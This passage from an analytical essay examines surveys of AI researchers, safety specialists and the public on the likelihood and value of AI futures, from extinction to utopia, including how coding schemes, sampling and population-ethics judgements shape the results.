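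Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has led four later surveys with nearly the same question, beginning in 2016. The question now concerns machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The examples have also changed, to "human extinction" for "extremely bad" and "rapid growth in human flourishing" for "extremely good". These differ greatly in scale, since extinction is permanent and rapid growth in flourishing might mean a few good decades. Respondents also have to decide for themselves whether a lasting dystopia, in which people survive, belongs in the worst category.

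Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, put this question to machine learning researchers in 2019, and 373 answered. The median answers, from the best outcome to the worst, were 20%, 27%, 16%, 10% and 2%. They add up to only 75% because each is the middle answer for its own category, so together they aren't any one person's forecast. About one respondent in nine saw no chance of a neutral or bad result.

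*How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (Grace, 2023) reports that respondents to the 2022 survey gave average probabilities of 24%, 26%, 18%, 17% and 14% to five outcomes, ordered from "extremely good" to "extremely bad". The median for "extremely bad" was 5%, but 9% of respondents gave it at least a 50% chance, up from 3% in 2016.

In 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues expanded the survey from two publication venues to six, and 2,778 researchers took part (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). The median probability given to "extremely bad" outcomes stayed at 5%, while the average fell to 9%. Almost two thirds of respondents gave some probability to both extremes, and nearly half of those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones still gave at least 5% to "extremely bad".

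### Supplying the missing values

The 2019 questionnaire codes "extremely good" as 2, "on balance good" as 1, neutral as 0, "on balance bad" as −1 and "extremely bad" as −2. Zhang and colleagues multiplied each code by its probability and added the results. They report an expected value of 0.59, roughly midway between neutral and "on balance good", and describe the researchers' outlook as positive.

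Applied to the 2022 averages, the same codes give

2 × 0.24 + 1 × 0.26 − 1 × 0.17 − 2 × 0.14 = 0.29.

This also looks mildly positive, but the result depends on codes that put human extinction exactly as far below neutral as rapid growth in flourishing is above it, and no respondent said so. If a respondent thinks extinction would be ten times as bad as the codes imply, because it would also end everything humanity might have done later, the code for "extremely bad" becomes −20 and the result is about −2.2. The table shows the 2022 averages under several sets of codes.

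| Extremely good | On balance good | Neutral | On balance bad | Extremely bad | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | +0.29 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −4 | +0.01 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −20 | −2.23 |
| 20 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −20 | +2.09 |

The result becomes negative when "extremely bad" falls below about −4.1, which makes it just over twice as bad as "extremely good" is good. Many people would rate it as even worse. The respondent in the last row also thinks the best outcomes are ten times better than the original codes allow, perhaps because flourishing might spread to other galaxies, and this makes the result positive again. All four rows use the same forecasts, so the surveys can't show whether AI researchers expect advanced AI to be good on balance.

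This effect comes from widening some of the gaps between categories but not others. Moving the zero would not cause it, because neutral and the average would move by the same amount. The 2022 questionnaire numbers the categories from 1 (best) to 5, also in equal steps.

The choice of codes can change which group of experts looks more hopeful. Müller and Bostrom published separate averages for the four groups they invited: people at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, people at conferences on artificial general intelligence, members of the Greek AI association, and the hundred most cited authors in the field. The last two columns below show the results of applying the 2019 codes to those averages, first unchanged and then with "extremely bad" set to −20.

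| Group | Extremely good | On balance good | Neutral | On balance bad | Extremely bad | Expected value, worst at −2 | Expected value, worst at −20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory | 17% | 24% | 23% | 17% | 18% | 0.05 | −3.2 |
| General intelligence | 28% | 25% | 12% | 12% | 24% | 0.21 | −4.1 |
| Greek association | 31% | 30% | 20% | 13% | 6% | 0.67 | −0.4 |
| Most cited authors | 20% | 40% | 19% | 13% | 8% | 0.51 | −0.9 |

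Scoring the categories in equal steps makes the general intelligence group more optimistic than the philosophers. Scoring extinction at −20 makes it the most pessimistic of all the groups, because its members gave the most probability to the worst category, "extremely bad". It becomes more pessimistic than the philosophers when the score for that category drops below about −4.7.

Researchers would learn a good deal more if each respondent, after dividing up the probabilities, also said how many times as far from neutral the worst category is as the best. They would then have to calculate each respondent's expected value before averaging, since people who fear extinction most may also think it most likely. Suppose one respondent gives the worst category a probability of 2% and a value of −2, and another gives it 26% and −38. Multiplying their average probability (14%) by their average value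 (−20) gives −2.8, but the average of their two products is about −5.

### What respondents count as extremely bad

Because "extremely bad" has no definition, Grace's team added more specific questions in 2022 and 2023. Each respondent got one of three versions at random. All three concern "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The table shows the 2023 results.

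| Cause and period in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, at any time | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Humans losing control of an AI is only one way AI advances could lead to extinction, yet the median answer was higher for it. Different people answered each version of the question, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the difference is a reason not to rely on the exact figures.

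In the journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compare these answers with those for the five categories. They suggest, because the medians are close, that most of the "extremely bad" outcomes respondents imagined involved extinction or something like it. The means fit this less well. On average, respondents gave "extremely bad" outcomes a 9% chance when told to assume that the machines would be built, and gave extinction or disempowerment a 16% chance without that assumption. If everyone regarded permanent disempowerment as extremely bad, the 9% should be the larger number.

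Some respondents may therefore think that humanity could permanently lose power without the result being extremely bad. They might picture kindly AIs that run everything and keep people as comfortable dependants. The five boxes may also have led people to spread their probability around, leaving less for the worst one. Telling these explanations apart would require asking respondents how bad disempowerment would be.

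Grace acknowledges part of this problem in AI Impacts' *FAQ* about the surveys. She writes that it isn't clear how much of the probability belongs to literal extinction, and that some respondents mentioned other disasters in their written comments. She adds that the distinction doesn't matter for many purposes. It matters a great deal for a scale with extinction at 0, because a future in which people live on as dependants could be far above or far below 0.

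Another part of the 2023 survey combines probability and value in a single rating. Grace and colleagues listed eleven scenarios and asked how much concern each deserves over the next thirty years. The spread of false information ranked highest, with 86% of respondents saying it deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern, compared with 73% for dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses. Respondents may think false information is more likely, rather than worse than a plague, but Grace and colleagues say they can't tell from their results which reason explains the ratings.

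### Newer answers from experts

Grace's team ran a fourth wave in 2024, but in October 2025 AI Impacts still described the results as coming soon. The 2023 answers date from the year after ChatGPT's launch, and opinions about AI can shift quickly. Between the 2022 and 2023 waves, the year by which researchers saw an even chance of machines outperforming people at every task moved thirteen years earlier.

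The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports more recent opinions from a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers. In April and May 2026, the institute asked the panel where AI will stand in 2040 on a scale of technological importance devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. On average, the experts gave a 35% chance to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10. Among experts and superforecasters who had also answered nine months earlier, the average expected level had risen. For the experts, it rose from 7.86 to 8.06.

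Silver's scale measures how large a change is, but not whether it is good or bad. An AI that ended all disease and an AI that ended humanity could both belong at level 10. A respondent who moves from level 8 to level 9 expects a larger change from AI, but may have become either more hopeful or more frightened.

The panel also asked whether AI's overall impact on the United States over the next 20 years would be positive or negative. 57.5% of the experts and 69.8% of the superforecasters predicted a somewhat or very positive impact. The question covers only one country and 20 years, so someone who expected prosperity for those 20 years and extinction afterward could still sincerely answer "very positive."

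### Seven categories of future

In 2022 Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, defined a finer set of seven outcome categories, mostly by comparison with described futures. The categories concern the whole region of space that humanity could in principle reach before meeting the limits set by cosmic expansion or the borders of an alien civilisation.

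| Category | Definition |
|---|---|
| Strong Utopia | At least 95% of the future's potential value is achieved |
| Weak Utopia | Worse than that, but at least as good as filling the reachable universe with glorious human civilisations, whose people lead more satisfying lives and suffer far fewer pointless misfortunes |
| Pretty Good | Worse than Weak Utopia, but at least as good as filling the reachable universe with lives like that of a fairly happy person in 2022 |
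| Conscious Meh | Worse than Pretty Good but no worse than an empty universe, with a lot of conscious experience |
| Unconscious Meh | The same range of value, with little or no conscious experience |
| Weak Dystopia | Worse than an empty universe, but not as bad as Strong Dystopia |
| Strong Dystopia | About as bad as physically possible |

These definitions give respondents much more information than "extremely good" does. They also put some familiar futures in surprising categories. Common-sense utopia has a hundred billion wonderfully happy people and nobody elsewhere. If value grows in proportion to the number of good lives, this future is far worse than a universe full of fairly happy people, so it counts as Conscious Meh. Someone who thinks extra people add little once a civilisation is large might call it a Weak Utopia.

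Only the 95% threshold is numerical, and the categories below it can be extremely wide. Soares guessed that giving up superintelligence would make the future orders of magnitude worse than using a superintelligence that shares our aims. If that means a factor of at least a hundred, a future worth 100 with superintelligence would be worth 1 or less without it. A future worth 1 could still count as Pretty Good or even as a Weak Utopia, a category that could also include futures worth 90.

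Soares then estimated the odds of each category in four scenarios. In the first, humans solve the problem of directing superintelligent AI at what they would ideally want. In the second, humans never develop superintelligence or greatly enhance their own minds. In the third, a random alien species arrives tomorrow with its own superintelligence. In the fourth, humans build a superintelligence that doesn't share their aims. He expected the first scenario to go best by a wide margin. In the fourth, he thought humanity would by default turn the reachable universe into a wasteland without value.

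His estimate for humans without superintelligence shows how heavily such numbers can depend on predictions. He put the odds at 4 to 1 (80%) that aliens, or an AI built by aliens, would eventually overpower us. He also guessed that a third of technologically advanced species accidentally destroy themselves with AI. Together, these give about a 53% chance of a takeover by living aliens and a 27% chance of one by runaway alien AIs, which he rounded to 50% and 30%. Humans keep control in the remaining 20%.

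To estimate how good an alien takeover would be, Soares also had to guess what aliens are like. He thought there was about a one in four chance that his general picture of minds contained a huge mistake. If it didn't, he put the odds that many advanced species are conscious at between 1 to 2 and 1 to 3. His best guess was that a future run by a random species would be much better than an empty universe, but orders of magnitude worse than a future run by humans without superintelligence. He called all these figures very rough and unstable.

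He also wrote "~0" for any probability above zero but below 0.5%. This rounding is sensible for a forecast, but it can leave out most of an expected value. If a respondent values Strong Dystopia at −10,000, on a scale where the best feasible future is 100, a 0.4% probability of it contributes −40 to the expected value.

Readers could enter their own probabilities, but one gave up partway because the instructions didn't specify whose idea of value to use. This could have meant the reader's own values, what the reader would value after long reflection, or some combination of what all humans would value after reflecting. The reader complained that the exercise combined two questions into one. A reply advised readers to use their own idea of what is good.

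This advice makes the exercise possible, but it also makes the answers hard to compare. Two readers could both be certain that AIs will fill the universe with simple, endless bliss, yet one could enter 100% for Strong Utopia and the other 100% for Conscious Meh.

Another reader asked whether two of the scenarios were good and bad by definition. The reply was that most people should agree about the scenario in which humans direct superintelligence as they would ideally want, which makes it a useful baseline. There is more room for disagreement about the other scenario, because an AI that doesn't exactly share our aims could still do something close to what we want or something wildly different.

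### Surveys of people who work on AI safety

In Bensinger's 2021 survey, 44 respondents estimated the probability that the future will be "drastically less" valuable than it could have been (the wording is disputed). The median estimate was 20% for such a loss caused by too little technical safety research and 30% for one caused by AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended. The mean for the second question was about 40%.

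Answers to the second question varied greatly by employer. The median was 70% among MIRI staff and 26% among OpenAI staff. It was also 26% among all respondents who named an employer other than MIRI.

The 75 respondents to Carlier, Clarke and Schuett's parallel survey put the probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI at a median of 10% and a mean of 23%. Their question covered deliberate misuse of AI as well as accidents, which if anything should have made the estimates higher than Bensinger's. Only one of the 43 respondents who named an employer worked at MIRI, compared with five of 27 in Bensinger's survey. Bensinger let people write any number, while Carlier, Clarke and Schuett offered a list with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%.

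In a February 2026 survey of 59 leaders in AI safety, the median probability of human extinction or disempowerment was 25%. This median is hard to interpret because the comments show that some respondents don't count it as a loss if a successor that shares our values takes over. For example, two respondents might both expect a 30% chance that AIs that share our values peacefully replace humanity, and a 10% chance that AIs without any worthwhile aims kill everyone. If one counts both outcomes and the other counts only the second, they would answer 40% and 10% because they value the first outcome differently, even though they agree on how likely each outcome is.

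The vote in the EA Forum's debate week recorded priorities rather than values, and doubts about which way its scale ran further weaken it as evidence. If the scale ran from −1 to 1 and a fifth of voters with otherwise typical views read it backwards, the average position would shrink to three fifths of its true size, and a clear majority view would look like mild disagreement.

In 2025, Lucius Caviola and Bradford Saad came closer to asking about value when they asked experts for forecasts about digital minds, meaning computer systems that have experiences. The forecasts covered the net welfare of these minds, or roughly whether their happiness will outweigh their suffering. The answer would be very useful to anyone trying to value a civilisation of AIs, because it would remove one of the largest factual uncertainties.

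But net welfare is a prediction about what a future would contain, and people can disagree about how to value it. If the minds have 100 units of happiness and 30 of suffering, their net welfare is 70. If suffering counts four times as much as happiness, which is the low end of MacAskill's range, the same future is worth 100 − 120, or −20. Someone who cares about knowledge or freedom would need to know more before giving any number.

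### Who chooses to answer

A common objection to all these surveys is that people worried about AI are the most likely to fill them in. Grace's team has the best defence against this, because they wrote to every author they could reach at the chosen venues, described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and paid $50 for a completed survey. About 95% of the people who answered at least one question reached the end, so few quit when the questions turned to extinction.

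Only 15% of the researchers contacted for the AI Impacts survey took part. If everyone else would have answered 0%, the true median would be 0%, and the replies alone cannot rule this out. Comparing respondents' opinions gives more persuasive evidence about possible bias. According to AI Impacts, respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment. Only about 10% of respondents said the subject was a particular interest of theirs. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were less likely than average to reply, and those who did reply gave higher risks, so their low response rate lowers the overall result.

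The 5% median is therefore probably a fair summary of what AI researchers would have said in 2023. No similar argument supports the surveys of safety specialists, since people usually enter that field because the risk worries them. The next table shows how much the answer depends on who is asked. The events differ somewhat from row to row. The first two rows come from a 2022 study by Karger and colleagues that Grace and colleagues cite for comparison.

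| Respondents | Event caused by AI | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the same study | Extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Authors at six AI venues, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment | 5% |
| Carlier, Clarke and Schuett's respondents, 2021 | Existential catastrophe | 10% |
| AI safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or disempowerment | 25% |
| Bensinger's respondents, 2021 | Drastic loss of value, from AI not doing what its deployers intended | 30% |
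| MIRI staff in Bensinger's survey | The same | 70% |

People who are interested in AI risk but don't work in the field also seem to give high estimates. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (2026), an audience answered a version of Grace's extinction question before a public event on AI risk. The median answer was in the 40–60% band, about ten times the AI researchers' figure. The paper lists the self-selected audience among the likely reasons for the gap, along with changes to the wording, a different answer format and two more years of progress in AI. Estimates were also high in a forecasting survey that the group AI Digest ran in 2025. Three quarters of participants gave "extremely bad" outcomes more than a 10% chance, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, which describes them as roughly junior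 AI professionals with views fairly common in the safety community.

Self-selection would be a different problem in a survey that asked for values rather than forecasts. A safety researcher may have chosen her job because she thinks extinction would be the worst thing that could happen. Even if her forecasts were excellent, her valuation of extinction would still be more extreme than most people's.

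Replacing safety specialists with a random sample of AI researchers would not solve this. Of the machine learning researchers who answered Zhang and colleagues, 91% were men, nearly the same share as among those who didn't reply, so the imbalance mostly reflects the profession rather than who chose to answer. Knowing how AI systems work may help these researchers predict what the systems will do, but it gives them no obvious advantage in judging whether a world of contented AIs is worth 2 or 70.

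## What the public has answered

Judging whole futures takes no expertise in AI, so it makes sense to ask the public too. Psychologists have asked ordinary people about value more directly than anyone has asked AI researchers, but their questions have mostly been about human extinction and populations of happy and unhappy people. On AI, pollsters have mostly asked what people fear and what they want to ban.

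### Which loss is greater

*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) asked 183 Americans whether human extinction would be bad, and 78% said it would. The question didn't measure how bad they thought it would be. One person may say "bad" because eight billion people would die, and another because humanity would lose a billion years of future history.

To separate these two reasons, the researchers adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants ranked three outcomes:

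- A: there is no catastrophe.
- B: a catastrophe immediately kills 80% of the world's population.
- C: a catastrophe immediately kills 100% of the world's population.

Participants who ranked A best and C worst then said whether the difference between A and B or the difference between B and C was greater "in terms of badness". Parfit's version compared peace with nuclear wars that kill 99% and 100% of people. The researchers dropped "peace" because of its pleasant associations, and lowered the 99% figure to make recovery more plausible.

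The second question tests cardinal judgement without asking for a number. If no catastrophe (A) is set at 100 and extinction (C) at 0, a respondent who finds the gap between B and C greater must place B above 50, and one who finds the gap between A and B greater must place it below 50. A choice between B and a gamble with equal chances of A and C would give the same information, but it would involve risk. By varying the death toll in B, researchers could find the toll at which each person places B at 50.

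A respondent needs little concern for the future to place B above 50. Suppose the lives of everyone alive today are worth 1, everything that comes after them is worth L, and humanity fully recovers from B. Then A is worth 1 + L, B is worth 0.2 + L and C is worth 0. B is more than half as good as A if L is greater than 0.6, which means that all later history matters more than 60% as much as the people alive now. Someone who counts only deaths would put B at 20.

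Even so, few people placed it above 50. Of the 257 British participants who saw the plain version, 213 gave the expected ranking. Only 23% of those 213 thought the gap between B and C was greater, a judgment the researchers describe as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

Other participants saw one of four altered versions. In one, the catastrophe killed zebras instead of humans. In another, it made people sterile instead of killing them. A third added a reminder to consider the long-term consequences, pointing out that humanity could recover from B but not from C. In the last, both A and B eventually led to a very long future "better than today in every conceivable way", with no war, crime or sadness.

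The researchers repeated the full experiment with Americans, and the first and last versions with Oxford students. All these samples together included about 2,500 people. The researchers also recruited 71 people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. The table shows what share of the people in each group who gave the expected ranking found extinction uniquely bad.

| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | People who put existential risk first |
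|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not asked | not asked |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | not asked | not asked |
| Long-term reminder | 50% | 39% | not asked | not asked |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate victims and neglect what would come later. The zebra and sterility versions support the first claim, since people feel less strongly about dead zebras and nobody dies in the sterility version. But the American result for sterility was close enough to the result for the plain version that chance could explain the difference. The reminder supports the second claim, because it roughly doubled the share in both countries without giving people any information they couldn't have worked out themselves.

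The very good future had the largest effect, but that version also stated that humanity would recover from B and that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture. The reminder stated only that humanity could recover, and the plain version didn't mention recovery. Someone who gives recovery at most an even chance should value B at no more than 0.2 + 0.5L, which is always less than half of 1 + L. A person who cares a great deal about the future but expects civilisation to collapse would therefore give the same answer as someone who doesn't care about it at all. Some of the rise from 50% to 77% may come from these additions rather than from the quality of the future.

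Separate evidence also suggests that the quality of the future matters. Among the first 183 Americans, those who expected a better future tended to judge extinction to be worse, with a correlation of 0.51. On average, they expected the future to be only slightly better than the present. If people assume a future much like the present when a question doesn't describe one, that would help explain why describing a utopia changes their answers.

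Participants who did better on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. The researchers suggest that careful thought may lead people to this view. This is plausible, but participants who are reminded of long-term consequences also learn which consideration the researcher thinks they have missed. A reminder about the victims' pain might have moved answers the other way.

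The percentages leave out everyone who gave a different ranking, including 34 of the 99 Oxford students who saw the plain version. A student who ranked B below C, thinking the survivors of B would envy the dead, did not reach the second question.

### Newer answers about extinction

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked Americans and Chinese whether extinction in the next 100 years would be good, bad or neither. In two American samples, 69% and 66% answered "bad", as did 70% in a Chinese sample. Between 21% and 27% answered "neither", and between 6% and 9% answered "good". The shares answering "bad" are lower than the 78% in the earlier study, but that study offered only "bad" and "not bad", with no middle option.

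The question put to the 2024 American sample defined extinction to mean that "no human being will ever live anymore". A world of flourishing AIs without humans fits that description, so the answers don't show whether people would feel differently about extinction if humans had a worthy successor.

Americans who were shown a list of reasons most strongly endorsed the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who die. The first two concern the long term, which people seemed to neglect in the plain version of the 2019 experiment. People may care about such losses but not think of them until they see them on a list.

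Coleman and colleagues also asked about priorities, and the answers depended heavily on whether people had to compare issues. In one sample, 63% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be "the very highest priority of governments and society in general". In another, people ranked it against seven other issues, and on average it came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, but ahead of transport and car crashes. Someone who ranks it low may still think extinction would be the worst possible event, but consider it unlikely or doubt that governments can prevent it.

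### How much happiness makes up for suffering

A civilisation spread over many galaxies would probably contain both happy and miserable minds, so how respondents rate it depends on how they weigh one against the other. In *Population ethical intuitions* (2022), Caviola, Althaus and colleagues studied such judgements in nine experiments with 5,776 participants.

In the first experiment, participants imagined a world of 1,000 people. Some were always extremely happy, with experiences like falling in love, and the rest were always extremely unhappy, with experiences like torture. Participants said what percentage would have to be happy for it to be better that this world existed than that it didn't. The average answer was 76%. Suppose each happy person adds 1 to the value of the world and each unhappy person subtracts w. If p is the share of happy people at which the world is exactly neutral,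 then

w = p / (1 − p).

With p at 76%, w is about 3. An unhappy person counts as much as three happy ones.

This could simply mean that torture is more intense than falling in love. In a later experiment, the researchers made both kinds of experience mild and told participants that the two were exactly equal in intensity, and that people in the imagined world would consider an hour of each, taken together, neither good nor bad. The average answer fell to 62%, which makes w about 1.6. The most common answer was 51%, and 37% of participants gave either 50% or 51%. Many people therefore weigh happiness and suffering equally, and the average is higher because others demand much more happiness.

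The difference between these weights can determine whether a future is worth having. The civilisation of digital minds with 100 units of happiness and 30 of suffering is worth −20 at the low end of MacAskill's range, 10 if w is 3, and 52 if w is 1.6.

Another experiment showed that people don't apply one weight consistently. Participants saw a scale from −100 (the worst suffering imaginable) through 0 to +100 (the greatest bliss imaginable), with −1 and +1 described as very mild. The researchers then varied whether the happy and unhappy people in the world were mildly or extremely so. The third column below shows the break-even share for someone who adds up the levels with equal weights, counting "mild" as 1 and "extreme" as 100.

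| Happy people | Unhappy people | Share happy needed by addition | Average answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme | Extreme | 50% | 72% |
| Mild | Mild | 50% | 65% |
| Mild | Extreme | 99% | 82% |
| Extreme | Mild | 1% | 62% |

The answers moved in the expected direction, but by far less than they would have if participants had simply added up happiness and suffering. In the last row, a world with 2% of its people in bliss and everyone else barely below neutral has a positive total, yet on average participants wanted a clear majority to be happy. They may have read "mild" as stronger than 1, or thought a world where most people are unhappy is bad however happy the rest are. Either way, a researcher can't use the weight a respondent gives suffering in one scenario to calculate how she would value another.

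All these questions concerned the value of a world. In preliminary studies, the researchers also asked what share of people would have to be happy before participants would push a button to create such a world, and participants required a higher share. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* reports an average of roughly 100 happy people for each unhappy one. A few very large answers can raise an average ratio a lot, and Caviola and colleagues warn that differences in framing may explain part of the gap. But the gap fits the distinction between hoping for an outcome and choosing it. A survey that asked people whether they would launch an AI civilisation could greatly overstate their hostility to it.

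### Whether more happy people make a future better

Some philosophers hold that creating happy people has no value in itself. Jan Narveson wrote that we favour making people happy but are "neutral about making happy people". On this view, extinction is bad for those who die and for those who would have wanted children, but not because trillions of happy people never exist. L would then be close to 0 in the calculation for Parfit's question.

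Most people don't seem to share this view. Caviola and colleagues asked participants to imagine adding one person to a world of a million people whose lives were neither good nor bad. On a scale from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better), they rated adding an extremely happy person 5.06 on average and adding an extremely unhappy one 3.08. These ratings are almost equally far from the midpoint of 4, so participants did not appear to give suffering the extra weight it received in the earlier experiments. The researchers suggest that people judge a change to a population differently from the population as a whole.

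The size of the existing population also affected the answers. The average answer was 5.64 for adding a happy person to an empty world and 4.74 for adding one to a world of ten billion. Someone who values total happiness should give the same answer to both, because the new person's life is equally happy. Over 98% of participants were willing to answer such questions, which is encouraging for anyone planning to ask about whole futures.

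The researchers then asked people to compare two civilisations that would last for millions of years. Everyone in both was equally happy, but one had ten times as many people. People answered on a scale from 1, a strong preference for the smaller civilisation, to 7, a strong preference for the larger. A separate group compared civilisations in which everyone was unhappy.

| Sizes compared | Everyone happy | Everyone unhappy |
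|---|---|---|
| 1,000 and 10,000 | 5.12 | 3.04 |
| 1 million and 10 million | 4.33 | 2.56 |
| 1 billion and 10 billion | 3.71 | 2.32 |

Respondents preferred a civilisation of ten thousand happy people to one of a thousand, but slightly preferred one billion to ten billion. When the people were unhappy, respondents preferred the smaller civilisation in every case, and more strongly as the numbers grew. The median ideal size for a happy civilisation was 1.5 million people. MacAskill and Moorhouse's common-sense utopia has a hundred billion, more than 60,000 times as many.

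Participants may not have accepted the scenario. The researchers told them that each civilisation had several Earth-like planets and no shortage of resources, and excluded those who rejected this. Some still mentioned overcrowding in their comments. The instructions also didn't rule out other humans elsewhere, so a participant could choose a small civilisation without wanting humanity to be small.

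When average and total happiness conflicted, participants gave weight to both. On a scale where 100 is the greatest bliss, they were about equally drawn to 1,000 people at level 100 and 100,000 people at level 70, although the second group has 70 times as much happiness in total. They preferred the 1,000 people at level 100 even to a billion people at level 50.

Concern for the average led participants to a preference that few philosophers would defend. They compared 1,000 people at level −100 with a population containing the same 1,000 people and another 1,000 at level −90, and tended to prefer the second, which has a better average but nearly twice as much suffering. Yet when the researchers asked about the principle, participants said it was bad to add unhappy people, even people less unhappy than the average. In two experiments, instructions to think hard led participants to give more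 weight to the total and less to the average.

Arithmetic may be part of the difficulty. In another experiment, fewer than half of the participants recognised that 4,000 people at happiness level 60 have the same total happiness as 6,000 people at level 40. But the participants who did the sums correctly still preferred higher averages.

These judgements largely determine the ratio of the best feasible future's value to that of common-sense utopia. If people in both are equally happy, a respondent who considers only average happiness should put the ratio at 1, however many galaxies the best future fills, while one who considers only total happiness might put it in the billions. Since most participants held views between these two and shifted when they reflected, a single quick question about the ratio would probably not give a stable number.

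### Favourites among twelve futures

The physicist Max Tegmark asked people about whole futures. His book *Life 3.0* describes twelve scenarios for the coming millennia, some with superintelligence and some without. In one, a benevolent AI runs society. In another, AIs replace humanity, but people regard them as worthy descendants. Readers could pick the scenario they preferred in an online survey run by the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded. *Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017) presents the answers of the first 14,866 participants.

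The survey also asked "Do you want there to be superintelligent AI?" and went on to ask who should be in control if it arrives, what a future civilisation should strive for, and whether life should spread into the cosmos. These questions are closer to the value of long-run futures than almost anything in an ordinary opinion poll. But the respondents chose to take part, and many had presumably come across the book or the institute.

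Someone's choice of a favourite also doesn't show how much better they think it is than the other futures. On a scale where extinction is 0 and the favourite is 100, one reader might put replacement by worthy descendants at 90 and another might put it at 0. If both readers' favourite was a utopia run by humans, the survey would record the same answer for each.

Even the order of the favourites can mislead when several scenarios are alike. Suppose 60% of respondents want humans in charge and split evenly among three such scenarios, while 25% choose the benevolent AI. The AI scenario then comes first, because the three human-led scenarios get only 20% each. Asking people to rank all twelve scenarios would avoid this problem, and asking them to compare the gaps between scenarios would also give information about how much they prefer one to another.

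### Digital minds and superintelligence

The longest-running survey about AIs that might have feelings is the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience survey. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) describes its early results as the first nationally representative data on the subject. The Sentience Institute, a research group that studies digital minds, questioned 1,232 Americans in the first wave in 2021. It found that 75% agreed that sentient AIs deserve respect and 48% agreed that they deserve to be included in the moral circle, the set of beings whose interests count.

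At the same time, most people support a ban on developing sentient AI. Support rose from 58% in 2021 to 62% in 2023 and 66% in 2024. In 2021, 63% also supported a ban on humans enhanced with AI, another possible kind of successor. These percentages exclude people who chose "no opinion".

People may support a ban because sentient AIs might harm people or because people might harm the AIs. The second reason applies only to people who think the AIs' welfare matters, so support for a ban doesn't show what someone thinks a world of sentient AIs would be worth. In 2021, the share who favoured respect and the share who favoured a ban added up to well over 100%, so many people must have favoured both.

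Many people are also unsure whether AIs are or could be sentient. In 2024, 17% of Americans thought sentient AIs already existed and 38% weren't sure. When asked whether sentient AIs were possible, 35% said yes, 25% said no and 40% weren't sure. If a survey asks people to rate a civilisation of AIs without saying that the AIs are conscious, many of the answers will depend on how likely people think it is that they are.

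Answers also depend on where the sample comes from. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, gave the 2024 questionnaire to 1,099 people recruited to match the census and to 1,510 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The Prolific group was also meant to be representative, but it was more liberal, less religious and more familiar with AI. In that group, 57% supported the ban, compared with 66% of the census-matched group, and people showed less moral concern for AIs. Adjusting for the measured differences between the groups did not reliably remove these gaps.

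Schubert and colleagues recruited their British participants through Prolific, and only 35% were women, so their figure of 23% is a poor estimate for Britain as a whole. The comparison between 23% and 77% is more trustworthy, because the researchers assigned people to the versions at random, so the groups should have been alike in other respects.

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports a survey of AI researchers and the public about other features of digital minds. It includes questions on whether AIs that have experiences would be more dangerous to humanity or behave more morally towards it, and whether people should protect their welfare. These questions are about how AIs and people would treat each other, and someone could expect them to get on well but still think a universe containing only AIs would be a terrible waste.

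Polls about more advanced AI mostly record worries. In an October survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), half of Americans thought it very likely that advanced AI would do significant harm to humanity "if developed without proper safeguards". Majorities also saw the benefits as good reasons to develop expert-level and superhuman AI, and the risks as good reasons not to. The survey doesn't measure how large the benefits would have to be to make up for a given risk.

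The July 2026 results in the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) come closer to the idea of a successor. Of the Americans surveyed, 64% at least somewhat agreed that using AI in science and technology would "make it too difficult to say what is human and what is not". The survey also found that 66% agreed it would "allow humanity to push beyond its current limits", and 59% that it would "cross boundaries that should not be crossed". If everyone answered the last two questions, at least a quarter agreed with both statements. Respondents may differ on whether going beyond human limits is progress or a loss of humanity.

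Gallup found that 59% of Americans expect AI to reduce the need for humans to perform important or creative tasks. This is a forecast about work, which respondents may welcome or dread. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of more than 4,400 adults, which Futurism reported, 47% said AI is bad for humanity and less than a third said it isn't. This is a value judgement, but not about any particular future. Many respondents may have been thinking about jobs, since 71% feared that AI would put large numbers of people permanently out of work.

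### Questions nobody has put to a representative sample

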